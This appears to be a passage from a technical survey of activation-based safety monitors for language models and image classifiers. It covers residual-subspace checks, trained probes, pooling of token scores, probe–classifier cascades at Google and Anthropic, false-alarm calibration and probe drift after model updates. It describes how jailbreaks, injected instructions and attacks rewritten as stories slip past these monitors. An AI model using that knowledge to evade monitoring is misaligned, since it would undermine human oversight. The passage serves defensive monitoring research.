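| CORE | 0.898 | 42.8% |

(Behpour and colleagues print 0.963 and 18.6% for GradOrth, but their results for the four collections average to the figures in the table. The CORE figures are likewise averages of its results on these four.)

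The projection seems to help GradOrth, since leaving out the SVD raised the FPR95 by almost 14 percentage points. The gain is surprisingly large, because even an unfamiliar image with half its squared feature length outside the subspace would keep 71% of its score. The projection can matter this much only if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images are close together.

In ActSub, the insignificant part helps mainly on textures, where adding it to the decisive part lowered the FPR95 from 43.5% to 11.0%. On the other three collections, adding it raised the FPR95 slightly. CORE ranks low in this comparison but had the best average across five networks and a wider range of images, so the ranking also depends heavily on the test.

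### How many directions to keep

The number of directions kept, k, can change the result more than the choice of formula. Suppose the three coordinates of normal activations are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10, 3 and 0.5. The first coordinate then accounts for 91.5% of the variance, and the first two account for 99.8%. Keeping at least 90% of the variance therefore requires one direction, while keeping at least 95% requires two.

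| Directions kept | Ratio for (3, 4, 0.5) | Ratio for (3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 1, ordinary variation in the second coordinate ends up in the residual and hides the unusual third coordinate. With k = 3, there is no residual left to measure. The right k depends on which directions unfamiliar inputs vary in, and we can't learn that from the normal data. ActSub's rule of equal lengths avoids a search for k, but it has no direct connection to detection either.

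The size of the reference set also limits k. A thousand prompts span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 directions in the residual stream of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. New harmless prompts will have a residual outside that span only because the operator collected too few examples.

### Harmless novelty and manipulation inside the subspace

A large residual does not imply a wrong or dangerous output. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) treats the null space of a layer's matrix A as a space of harmless perturbations. If Aδ = 0, then A(x + δ) = Ax, so the next layer receives the same values no matter how large δ is. A new camera or an unusual file format might shift images in such directions. A check on those directions would flag images that the classifier handles correctly, and the operator would have to add those images to the reference set.

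An attack on a classifier, by contrast, must change the class scores, so it has to move the activation along directions that the last layer uses. Changing the pixels may also move the activation along the null space, though the attack doesn't require this, and experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

Some manipulations leave no residual. In the three-dimensional example, changing (3, 4, 0) to (−3, −4, 0) could change the predicted class, but both points have a ratio of 0. The point (300, 400, 0) also has a ratio of 0, although a distance check would easily catch it. An attack that gives a picture of a cat the internal values of a normal picture of a dog would pass both the ratio check and the distance check.

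A detector can instead look for signs of attack inside the subspace. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) projects each layer's activations onto their main directions and discards the rest. It then trains a nearest-neighbour classifier for each layer to assign the projected activations to one of the network's classes. A residual check could run alongside such a detector, since the two examine different parts of the activation.

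### Evidence on attacks and language models

The benchmark results for ActSub, P-OCS, CORE and GradOrth measure only the detection of unfamiliar images, not of adversarial images, jailbreaks or injected instructions.

The most direct evidence on attacks comes from an older paper, *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016), which projected the activations of one layer of an image classifier onto their principal directions. Adversarial images looked like normal ones along the two most prominent directions, but along the 3,547th and 3,844th, some deviated much further from the mean than normal images did.

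This supports the idea that attacks can leave traces in directions where normal data hardly vary, but only some of the images showed the effect. The deviations are expressed in units of each direction's standard deviation on normal data, which is very small for these directions. A deviation of ten standard deviations could add almost nothing to the length of the residual, because the directions just outside the subspace vary much more. A Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance, would give it full weight. The 2016 result is therefore better evidence for examining low-variance directions than for scoring them with a residual ratio.

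*Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) projects activations onto random subspaces and checks whether the results are consistent, so it doesn't test whether attacks leave the subspace of normal data. It reports success against several attacks, including FGSM and PGD.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) breaks hidden states and attention outputs into a few factors and uses them to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. In Mamba, a non-transformer language model, the separation appeared in early layers and grew with depth. This suggests that a low-dimensional summary of the internal values can contain signs of an attack. An orthogonality check would discard that summary and score only the remaining part of those values.

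The classifier-based versions also transfer poorly to language models. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 features into scores for about 128,000 tokens, so it need not have a null space. An operator could still fit a subspace to normal activations at a middle layer and compute the residual ratio for each prompt.

Sheta and colleagues' pilot on GradSafe came close to such a test for gradients. They compared the direction of the part of the gradient outside the benign subspace with the stored unsafe gradient, but did not test whether the length of that part differs between attacks and benign conversations.

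## Trained probes on language models in use

Unlike the distance, sparsity and orthogonality checks, a trained probe learns from labelled examples of attacks, so it can ignore the many harmless ways an input can be unusual. This makes it much more accurate on familiar kinds of attack, as the supervised probe was in the comparison with FreqMask-KM.

The labels also limit what a probe can detect. A linear probe responds to one direction in activation space, and a new kind of attack may not move the activations along that direction. For example, a probe with the direction (1, 0) gives the activations (1, 0) and (1, 50) the same score. If normal activations lie near the origin, a distance check would flag (1, 50).

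### Pooling the scores of many tokens

A linear probe estimates the probability that an activation x comes from a harmful input:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b to bring p close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for benign ones. The logit, z = w·x + b, is positive when p is above 0.5. For activations with 4,096 entries, training sets only 4,097 numbers.

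A prompt of n tokens gives n logits, which the probe has to pool into one score. Common ways to do this are:

- **Mean:** average all the logits.
- **Moving average:** keep a running average like the one in the drift charts, with a weight of α on the newest logit, and take the highest value it reaches.
- **Attention:** take a weighted average, Σ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σ exp(q·xⱼ), where the learned vector q sets each token's weight and v sets its score.
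- **Maximum over windows:** average every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens, and keep the highest average.

Suppose harmless tokens have a logit of −2, alarming tokens have a logit of 3, and a pooled score above 0 raises an alarm. An attack has five harmless tokens, then three alarming ones, then four more harmless ones. A benign prompt, also 12 tokens long, has one alarming token in sixth place, perhaps the word "exploit" in a question about history. In the table, attention gives alarming tokens ten times the weight of harmless ones, the moving average uses α = 0.5, and the windows are three tokens long.

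| Pooling | Attack, 9 harmless tokens | Same attack, 1,000 harmless tokens | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.75 | −1.99 | −1.58 |
| Attention | 1.85 | −1.85 | 0.38 |
| Moving average | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| Highest single token | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Highest window average | 3 | 3 | −0.33 |

The mean misses the attack even in the short text. Attention detects it there but not among 1,000 harmless tokens, because the combined weight of the harmless tokens is too large. The moving average and the single-token maximum detect it at any length, but a single alarming word also triggers them. Only the window average gives the right result in all three cases, and that depends on the harmful passage being about as long as the window.

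Taking a maximum also makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, as it did on long conversations. If each window of a harmless text had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 900,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash for detecting requests for help with cyber-attacks. The 3,175 training examples included 1,928 short attacks and only 41 multi-turn attacks. They deliberately chose test data that differed from the training and validation data. For example, the ordinary benign prompts used to set thresholds were unrelated to coding, while those in the test were all coding requests from real users.

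The test prompts differed from the training and validation data most in length, since neither dataset contained long prompts. For the test, the researchers surrounded short requests with code from software repositories, which produced benign prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, they put the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

All the probes except the plain linear ones pass each token's activation through a small two-layer network before pooling. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a design with ten attention heads, each with its own q and v, that computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the maximum. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

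To set a threshold, they minimised a weighted average of the error rates eᵢ on the different validation sets:

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives" (benign security questions that resemble attacks). Real attacks are rare, so an operator can tolerate missing some of them more easily than bothering ordinary users. The table gives the main error rates on the test data. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify each request from its text.

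| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Benign security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Automated red teaming missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
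| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The long-prompt results follow the pattern of the invented example. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so the mean-pooled probe missed nearly all of them. The moving average caught nearly all of them but flagged about one in seven long benign prompts and three-quarters of the benign security conversations. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged no long benign prompts. (The paper attributes its failure on long prompts to too many alarms, but these figures show too few.)

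The selected probe worked on long inputs without any long training examples, but it often missed disguised attacks. For the automated red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once as a story or scenario that contained the harmful request. An automated judge then checked that the response was still harmful, in case the rewriting had made the request innocent. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts but only 2.4% of attacks wrapped in publicly known jailbreak templates. The moving-average probe missed far fewer of the rewritten attacks, but it also flagged most conversations about security, so it would be expected to catch most attacks.

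Some of the test sets seem to be small. The percentages for benign security conversations are consistent with a set of 61 conversations, of which the selected probe flagged seven. With so few conversations, the probe's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

The published overall errors don't match the stated weights, but they do match if a missed attack is weighted 2 instead of 5. The mean-pooled linear probe has a lower published error (6.2%) than the moving average (8.6%). With a weight of 5, the errors would be 12.3% and 8.5%, so the moving average would do better. The ranking of simple probes therefore depends on how much weight an operator gives to missed attacks.

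The selected probe's published overall error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. Kramár and colleagues claim in places that their probes outperform the language models, but on these figures the selected probe beats only Flash Lite. A better argument for using the probe is that it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier.

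Adding long prompts to the training data also worked. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts, but training used 22 times the resources. In a model with 4,096 two-byte entries per activation, a single layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 GB, so the activations for a large set of such prompts don't fit in an accelerator's memory.

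The researchers also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It evaluated about 2,500 designs, and the ones it arrived at also pool by taking maxima. The best had an overall error of 2.5%, too close to the selected probe's error to tell which is better. The search score included performance on some long prompts, so the best design's success on long prompts is less surprising.

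Windows helped because the test prompts were longer than the training prompts. On 12 public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, ordinary attention pooling did at least as well as windows. An operator whose users write only short prompts may therefore gain nothing from a more complicated design.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

In the two-threshold cascade described earlier, a language model decides only the requests whose probe scores fall between a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. The probe uses negligible compute, so the cascade's average compute per request is roughly that of a language model call multiplied by the share of requests between the thresholds. If that share is 2%, the cascade uses about one-fiftieth as much compute as sending every request to the language model.

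To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a system that sends every validation request to the language model. They then move requests to the probe, starting with those it scores highest and lowest. Each request moved saves a language model call and can raise or lower the total error, which falls if the probe is right where the language model is wrong. The method smooths the error curves for the two ends, then repeatedly moves requests from whichever end adds the least error per call saved. This gives the lowest error achievable for each number of language model calls.

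Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The setting with the lowest error sent 8% of requests to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. Sending more requests than that to Flash made the results worse. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

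A cascade helps only when the probe's score is inconclusive. If a disguised attack scores below τ₁, the cascade doesn't send it to the language model. An operator can lower τ₁ to catch more of these attacks, but this also sends more harmless requests to the language model.

### Anthropic's classifiers on Claude traffic

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published figures from real traffic for a similar cascade designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe that scores both the prompt and the response while Claude is writing, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. The probe reads the activations of every layer.

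Training a probe to score a response as it appears is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same ordinary question. A standard loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet.

The solution has two parts. During training, the probe averages its logits over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed logit z̄ₜ at each position t. The loss then weights the positions by

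wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions and τ, here 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A position with a smoothed logit of 3 counts 148 times as much as one with a logit of −2. In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening therefore has little influence on the loss, and the probe can score it as harmless without penalty. In a benign exchange, any position that looks harmful dominates the loss, so training strongly discourages false alarms. This suits a system in which one alarm is enough to stop the response.

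When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs to store only one number. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get weapons-related information out of Claude, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost as few as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. All classifiers had thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse, as did leaving out the smoothing or the weighted loss. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which matters to chemists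 and biologists even if the average false-alarm rate is low.

Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so one could more often offset the other's errors. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) had reported that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did almost as well.

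The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's, whereas in the Gemini cascade the second classifier decides alone. The probe depends on Sonnet's activations, so a new model would need its own probe.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran in a "shadow deployment", which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 500 exchanges in a million. Nobody labelled the traffic, so the 0.05% includes any genuine attacks the system caught. Since nearly all traffic is presumably benign, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%.

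This is far below the 0.7% of ordinary prompts that the selected Gemini probe flagged, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Weapons questions are rarer, and they are easier to tell apart from everyday requests than cyber-attacks are from coding. The Gemini figure is also for a probe without a second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the system with three others that they built.

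| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

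The main benefit of the probe is that it takes little compute. The final system uses about an eighth of the compute of the cascade without probes, but refuses slightly more traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added compute at about 1% if the system guarded Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run, because the second-stage classifier would still use the same amount.

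That summary also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the older system, which refused 0.073%. The rates come from different models and periods, so some of either difference may be due to changes in traffic.

The last column of the table comes from people who earned rewards for breaking the systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The final system had one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The cascade without probes would be expected to have 1.7 in that many attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. Even a system with the older system's rate would have one or none about 12% of the time. The final system therefore seems at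 least as hard to break as the others, but the evidence that it is harder is weak.

### Attacks from datasets outside the training data

Anthropic and Google DeepMind can train probes on data from their own red-teaming and users, but a smaller operator is more likely to use public collections of attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how well a probe trained on such collections works on data from a new source. The benchmark combined 18 public datasets, which together held about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The probe read one activation from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at the final token of the user's message, so the results don't depend on a pooling method.

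The usual test splits each dataset's prompts between training and test data. Fomin instead held out one dataset at a time for testing and trained on the others.

| Model | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop probably occurs because many of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts. A probe can then do well in the usual test by recognising a prompt's source, for example by learning that anything formatted like an email from the Enron corpus is harmless. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Part of the drop may instead occur because the held-out AUROC pools scores from many separately trained probes whose scales may differ.

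At two fixed thresholds on the estimated probability, the Llama probe had the following results on held-out datasets.

| Kind of input | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Instructions hidden in tool responses | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract a secret password | 79.2% | 68.7% |
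| Mixed attack collections | 83.3% | 74.9% |
| Benign prompts (false alarms) | 6.8% | 3.7% |

Within these averages, results differ widely between datasets of the same kind. At the lower threshold, the probe caught 90.8% of harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% in HarmBench. The near-perfect result on tool responses comes from a single dataset, on which the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught nothing. False alarms at the lower threshold were also uneven, occurring on 17.4% of Enron emails but only 0.4% of Dolly 15K prompts, and emails accounted for more than 60% of all false alarms. An email assistant using this probe would therefore raise false alarms much more often than the 6.8% average.

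A probe can become much less accurate when its training data has no examples from the relevant category. With only AdvBench or only HarmBench missing from training, accuracy on the two sets averaged 71.1%. With both missing, it fell to 44.6%, although the training data still included jailbreaks and injected instructions. When jailbreaks were the category held out, accuracy on them fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, so what a probe learns from one kind of attack sometimes carries over to another.

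Fomin also tried to remove information about the source dataset from the activations. Projecting out the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the dataset directions raised detection by 21 points on one set of injected instructions and lowered it by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that identify an attack, as benign and unsafe gradients seemed to in the GradSafe experiments. Six other attempts to close the gap, including reweighting the training data, changed accuracy by one point or less.

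The trained probe did somewhat better than a distance-based method, even on unfamiliar datasets. The distance method, which assigns each prompt to the nearer of the benign and malicious averages by Mahalanobis distance, was 76.0% accurate, compared with 81.8% for the probe. On two sets of hidden instructions, it caught about a third of attacks, while the probe caught 63% and 71%. But it also flagged fewer than half as many Enron emails as the probe did, so part of the difference is that it flags prompts less readily.

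Comparing a probe with a text classifier at the same false-alarm rate avoids this problem. The table compares the probe with Llama Guard 3 and with PromptGuard 2, a small classifier built to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions.

| False-alarm rate | Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Instructions in emails, code or tables caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
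| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks and hidden instructions as Llama Guard, but it was much worse at catching plain harmful requests. At 0.4%, it caught only about a fifth of the jailbreaks and hidden instructions, about half as many as PromptGuard. Even 0.4% is eight times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged.

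## Setting the threshold and keeping false alarms at the promised rate

How low the false-alarm rate needs to be depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks, and its monitor catches 90 of the attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the other 999,900 prompts produce 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 is genuine.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
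|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The lower rows are optimistic because they keep detection at 90%, although a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. If the 100 attacks were jailbreaks and the monitor were Fomin's probe, a false-alarm rate of 3% would mean 56 true alarms and about 30,000 false ones, while a rate of 0.4% would mean 20 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones. At the stricter threshold, each alarm is more likely to be real, but 80 attacks get through instead of 44.

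These numbers matter most if an alarm blocks the prompt. At a 1% rate, the service would refuse 111 harmless prompts for every attack it stopped, and someone who sends 20 prompts a day would be wrongly refused about every five days. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) mentions passing the response to a stronger checker or a human reviewer instead of halting it. At one minute per alarm, human review would take 168 hours per million prompts at a 1% rate and 18 hours at 0.1%.

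Adding a second, stronger automatic check can make a 1% false-alarm rate workable. If the second check also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign prompts, it reduces the 10,089 alarms to 81 true and 100 false ones. This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely because the second check receives only the benign prompts that looked suspicious enough for the first to flag. If the second check flagged 19.7% of those prompts, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with benign security conversations, about 1,970 false alarms would remain, and only 4% of the remaining alarms would be true. An operator should measure the second check's false-alarm rate on prompts that the first check has flagged.

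### Choosing a threshold from benign scores

To set a threshold, an operator scores benign prompts that the monitor wasn't trained on and sorts the scores. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the monitor flags any input that scores at least that high. The threshold therefore depends on the few highest-scoring prompts, and a different sample of 1,000 would give a different threshold.

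If the threshold is the rth highest of m independent benign scores, and no two scores are equal, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1. The table shows the middle 95% of this distribution for a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Benign prompts | Threshold | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 300 | 3rd highest | 0.2% to 2.4% |
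| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 50th highest | 0.7% to 1.3% |

A threshold set on a few hundred benign prompts to give a 1% false alarm rate could easily give 2% or 0.2% instead. Testing it on another few hundred prompts doesn't measure the rate precisely either, because a monitor with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of raising no alarms on 300 benign prompts.

### What a finite-sample guarantee assumes

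An operator who needs more assurance can choose a stricter threshold to allow for this uncertainty. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the beta distribution to set the threshold at the r-th highest benign score, where r is the largest rank that keeps the true false-alarm rate below the limit with 95% confidence. With 1,000 benign prompts and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, and the monitor flags only prompts that score above it. The true rate then averages about 0.5%, half the permitted rate, so the monitor catches fewer of the inputs it is meant to detect than it would at the full 1%.

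The rule also needs a minimum number of prompts. The strictest threshold it can choose is the highest benign score. That threshold is too low only if all m prompts score below the true 1% point, which has a probability of 0.99ᵐ. For a limit α and a permitted failure probability δ, the requirement is therefore

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

To keep the false-alarm rate within a given limit at 95% confidence, the rule requires at least 29 benign cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, it gives no usable threshold.

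Schirmer and colleagues also test a weaker guarantee, which limits the average false-alarm rate over many possible calibration sets. If k of n benign examples set off the alarm, (k + 1)/(n + 1) must be no higher than the limit. With 1,000 examples and a limit of 1%, at most nine can set off the alarm, which is almost the same as the simple rule allows. But the operator has only one calibration set, and in this example the true false-alarm rate would exceed 1% for nearly half of such sets.

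Both guarantees assume that the benign examples come from the same population as future traffic and that the monitor does not change. The stronger one also requires the examples to be independent, which messages from the same conversation are not. The population assumption failed badly in earlier results. GradSafe's threshold, chosen with synthetic conversations, flagged more than 90% of real ones, and SAE thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless inputs flagged 12% to 92% of those from new sources.

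Gao tested certified thresholds on four tasks. One used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents encounter injected instructions. A probe read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model just after the injection and predicted whether the agent would follow the injected instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. The table gives the results for probes that used only activations.

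| What the probe predicts | Benign cases for the threshold | AUROC | False alarms / detection, 5% limit | False alarms / detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| A model's refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Agents obeying injected instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Agents failing web tasks | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

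On AgentDojo, the threshold for the 10% limit should have kept the true rate of false alarms below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%) set off false alarms. Gao calculates that this would happen only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test used different user tasks, which was apparently enough to break the guarantee. Two other monitors, one of which didn't use activations, had false alarm rates of 20.0% on the same cases.

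The guarantee also doesn't ensure useful detection. Another AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Even the two best probes in the table miss between a fifth and half of what they should detect. Schirmer and colleagues also found that detection depends on the quality of the score. With false alarms controlled, their monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs when it used a checker trained on that kind of data, but fewer than 80% on another dataset with a general-purpose checker.

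In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal probe for performance at low false-alarm rates instead of overall ranking. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell. An operator who chose between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the one that performed worse at that limit. At the 5% limit, the same approach reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so it isn't reliably better.

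### Frozen probes after a model update

A threshold can also stop working when the traffic stays the same but a model update changes the activations the probe reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, left most probes intact, while fine-tuning often made them stale. The signal was usually still present after fine-tuning, but the probe's direction no longer lined up with it. The paper's criteria for staleness use only AUROC.

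Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from the average activation at one layer, and set a threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor, left the probe and threshold unchanged, and scored the same prompts again. The study covered 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two updates were tested on two datasets, which gave 18 combinations of update and dataset. Each result is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

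The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes was stale by the earlier paper's criteria. The table shows the largest changes in each direction and one update between two versions of a base model.

| Update | False-alarm rate after the update, relative to before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
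|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | about 15 times | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | about 3 times | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about a twentieth | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The worst case is the first row, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On the million prompts in the opening example, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000. Users would soon complain if the alarms blocked their prompts. The change in the last row is harder to notice, because the monitor raises fewer alarms while missing far more attacks.

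In the first phase of the study, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine cells. In the second, which mostly compared instruction-tuned models with later ones, it at least doubled in two of nine. This difference does not establish that later updates are safer, because the phases also differed in how they formatted and read the prompts. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position, no update doubled the rate and three at least halved it. The direction of the change therefore depends on the details of the probe as well as on the update.

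A controlled fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the kind of training matters. Shire and Kim trained the Mistral base model on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate in the worst layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times with the general data. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run on one model, but the experiment indicates that an update meant to make a model safer can raise its monitor's false-alarm rate.

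### Why the ranking survives

False alarms can increase fifteenfold while the AUROC stays almost the same. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in the drift example, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-alarm rate. If an update raises every benign score by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of benign prompts reach it.

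Suppose also that harmful scores have mean 2 and the same spread. If the update raises them by 1.3 as well, each harmful prompt still outscores the same benign prompts, so the AUROC doesn't change.

| | Bell curve, before | Bell curve, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 15.2% | 1.01% | 15.12% |
| Detection rate | 37% | 83% | 39.6% | 79.1% |
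| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.917 | 0.911 |

The shift of 1.3 was chosen to match Mistral's false-alarm rate, and the mean of 2 for harmful inputs was chosen to match its AUROC. The resulting detection rates were not fitted to the measured ones but are close to them.

The spread of the scores can change too. If the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation rose to 1.5, the same threshold would flag 6% of benign prompts. In a test registered in advance, Shire and Kim checked whether changes in the mean and standard deviation could explain their results. They shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. In the second phase, this reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% when they only shifted the scores. Many of these rates had hardly changed, though,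 so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, shifting and stretching matched 77%, and shifting alone matched 41%. The method needs scores from after the update, so it can explain a change in the false-alarm rate but can't predict one.

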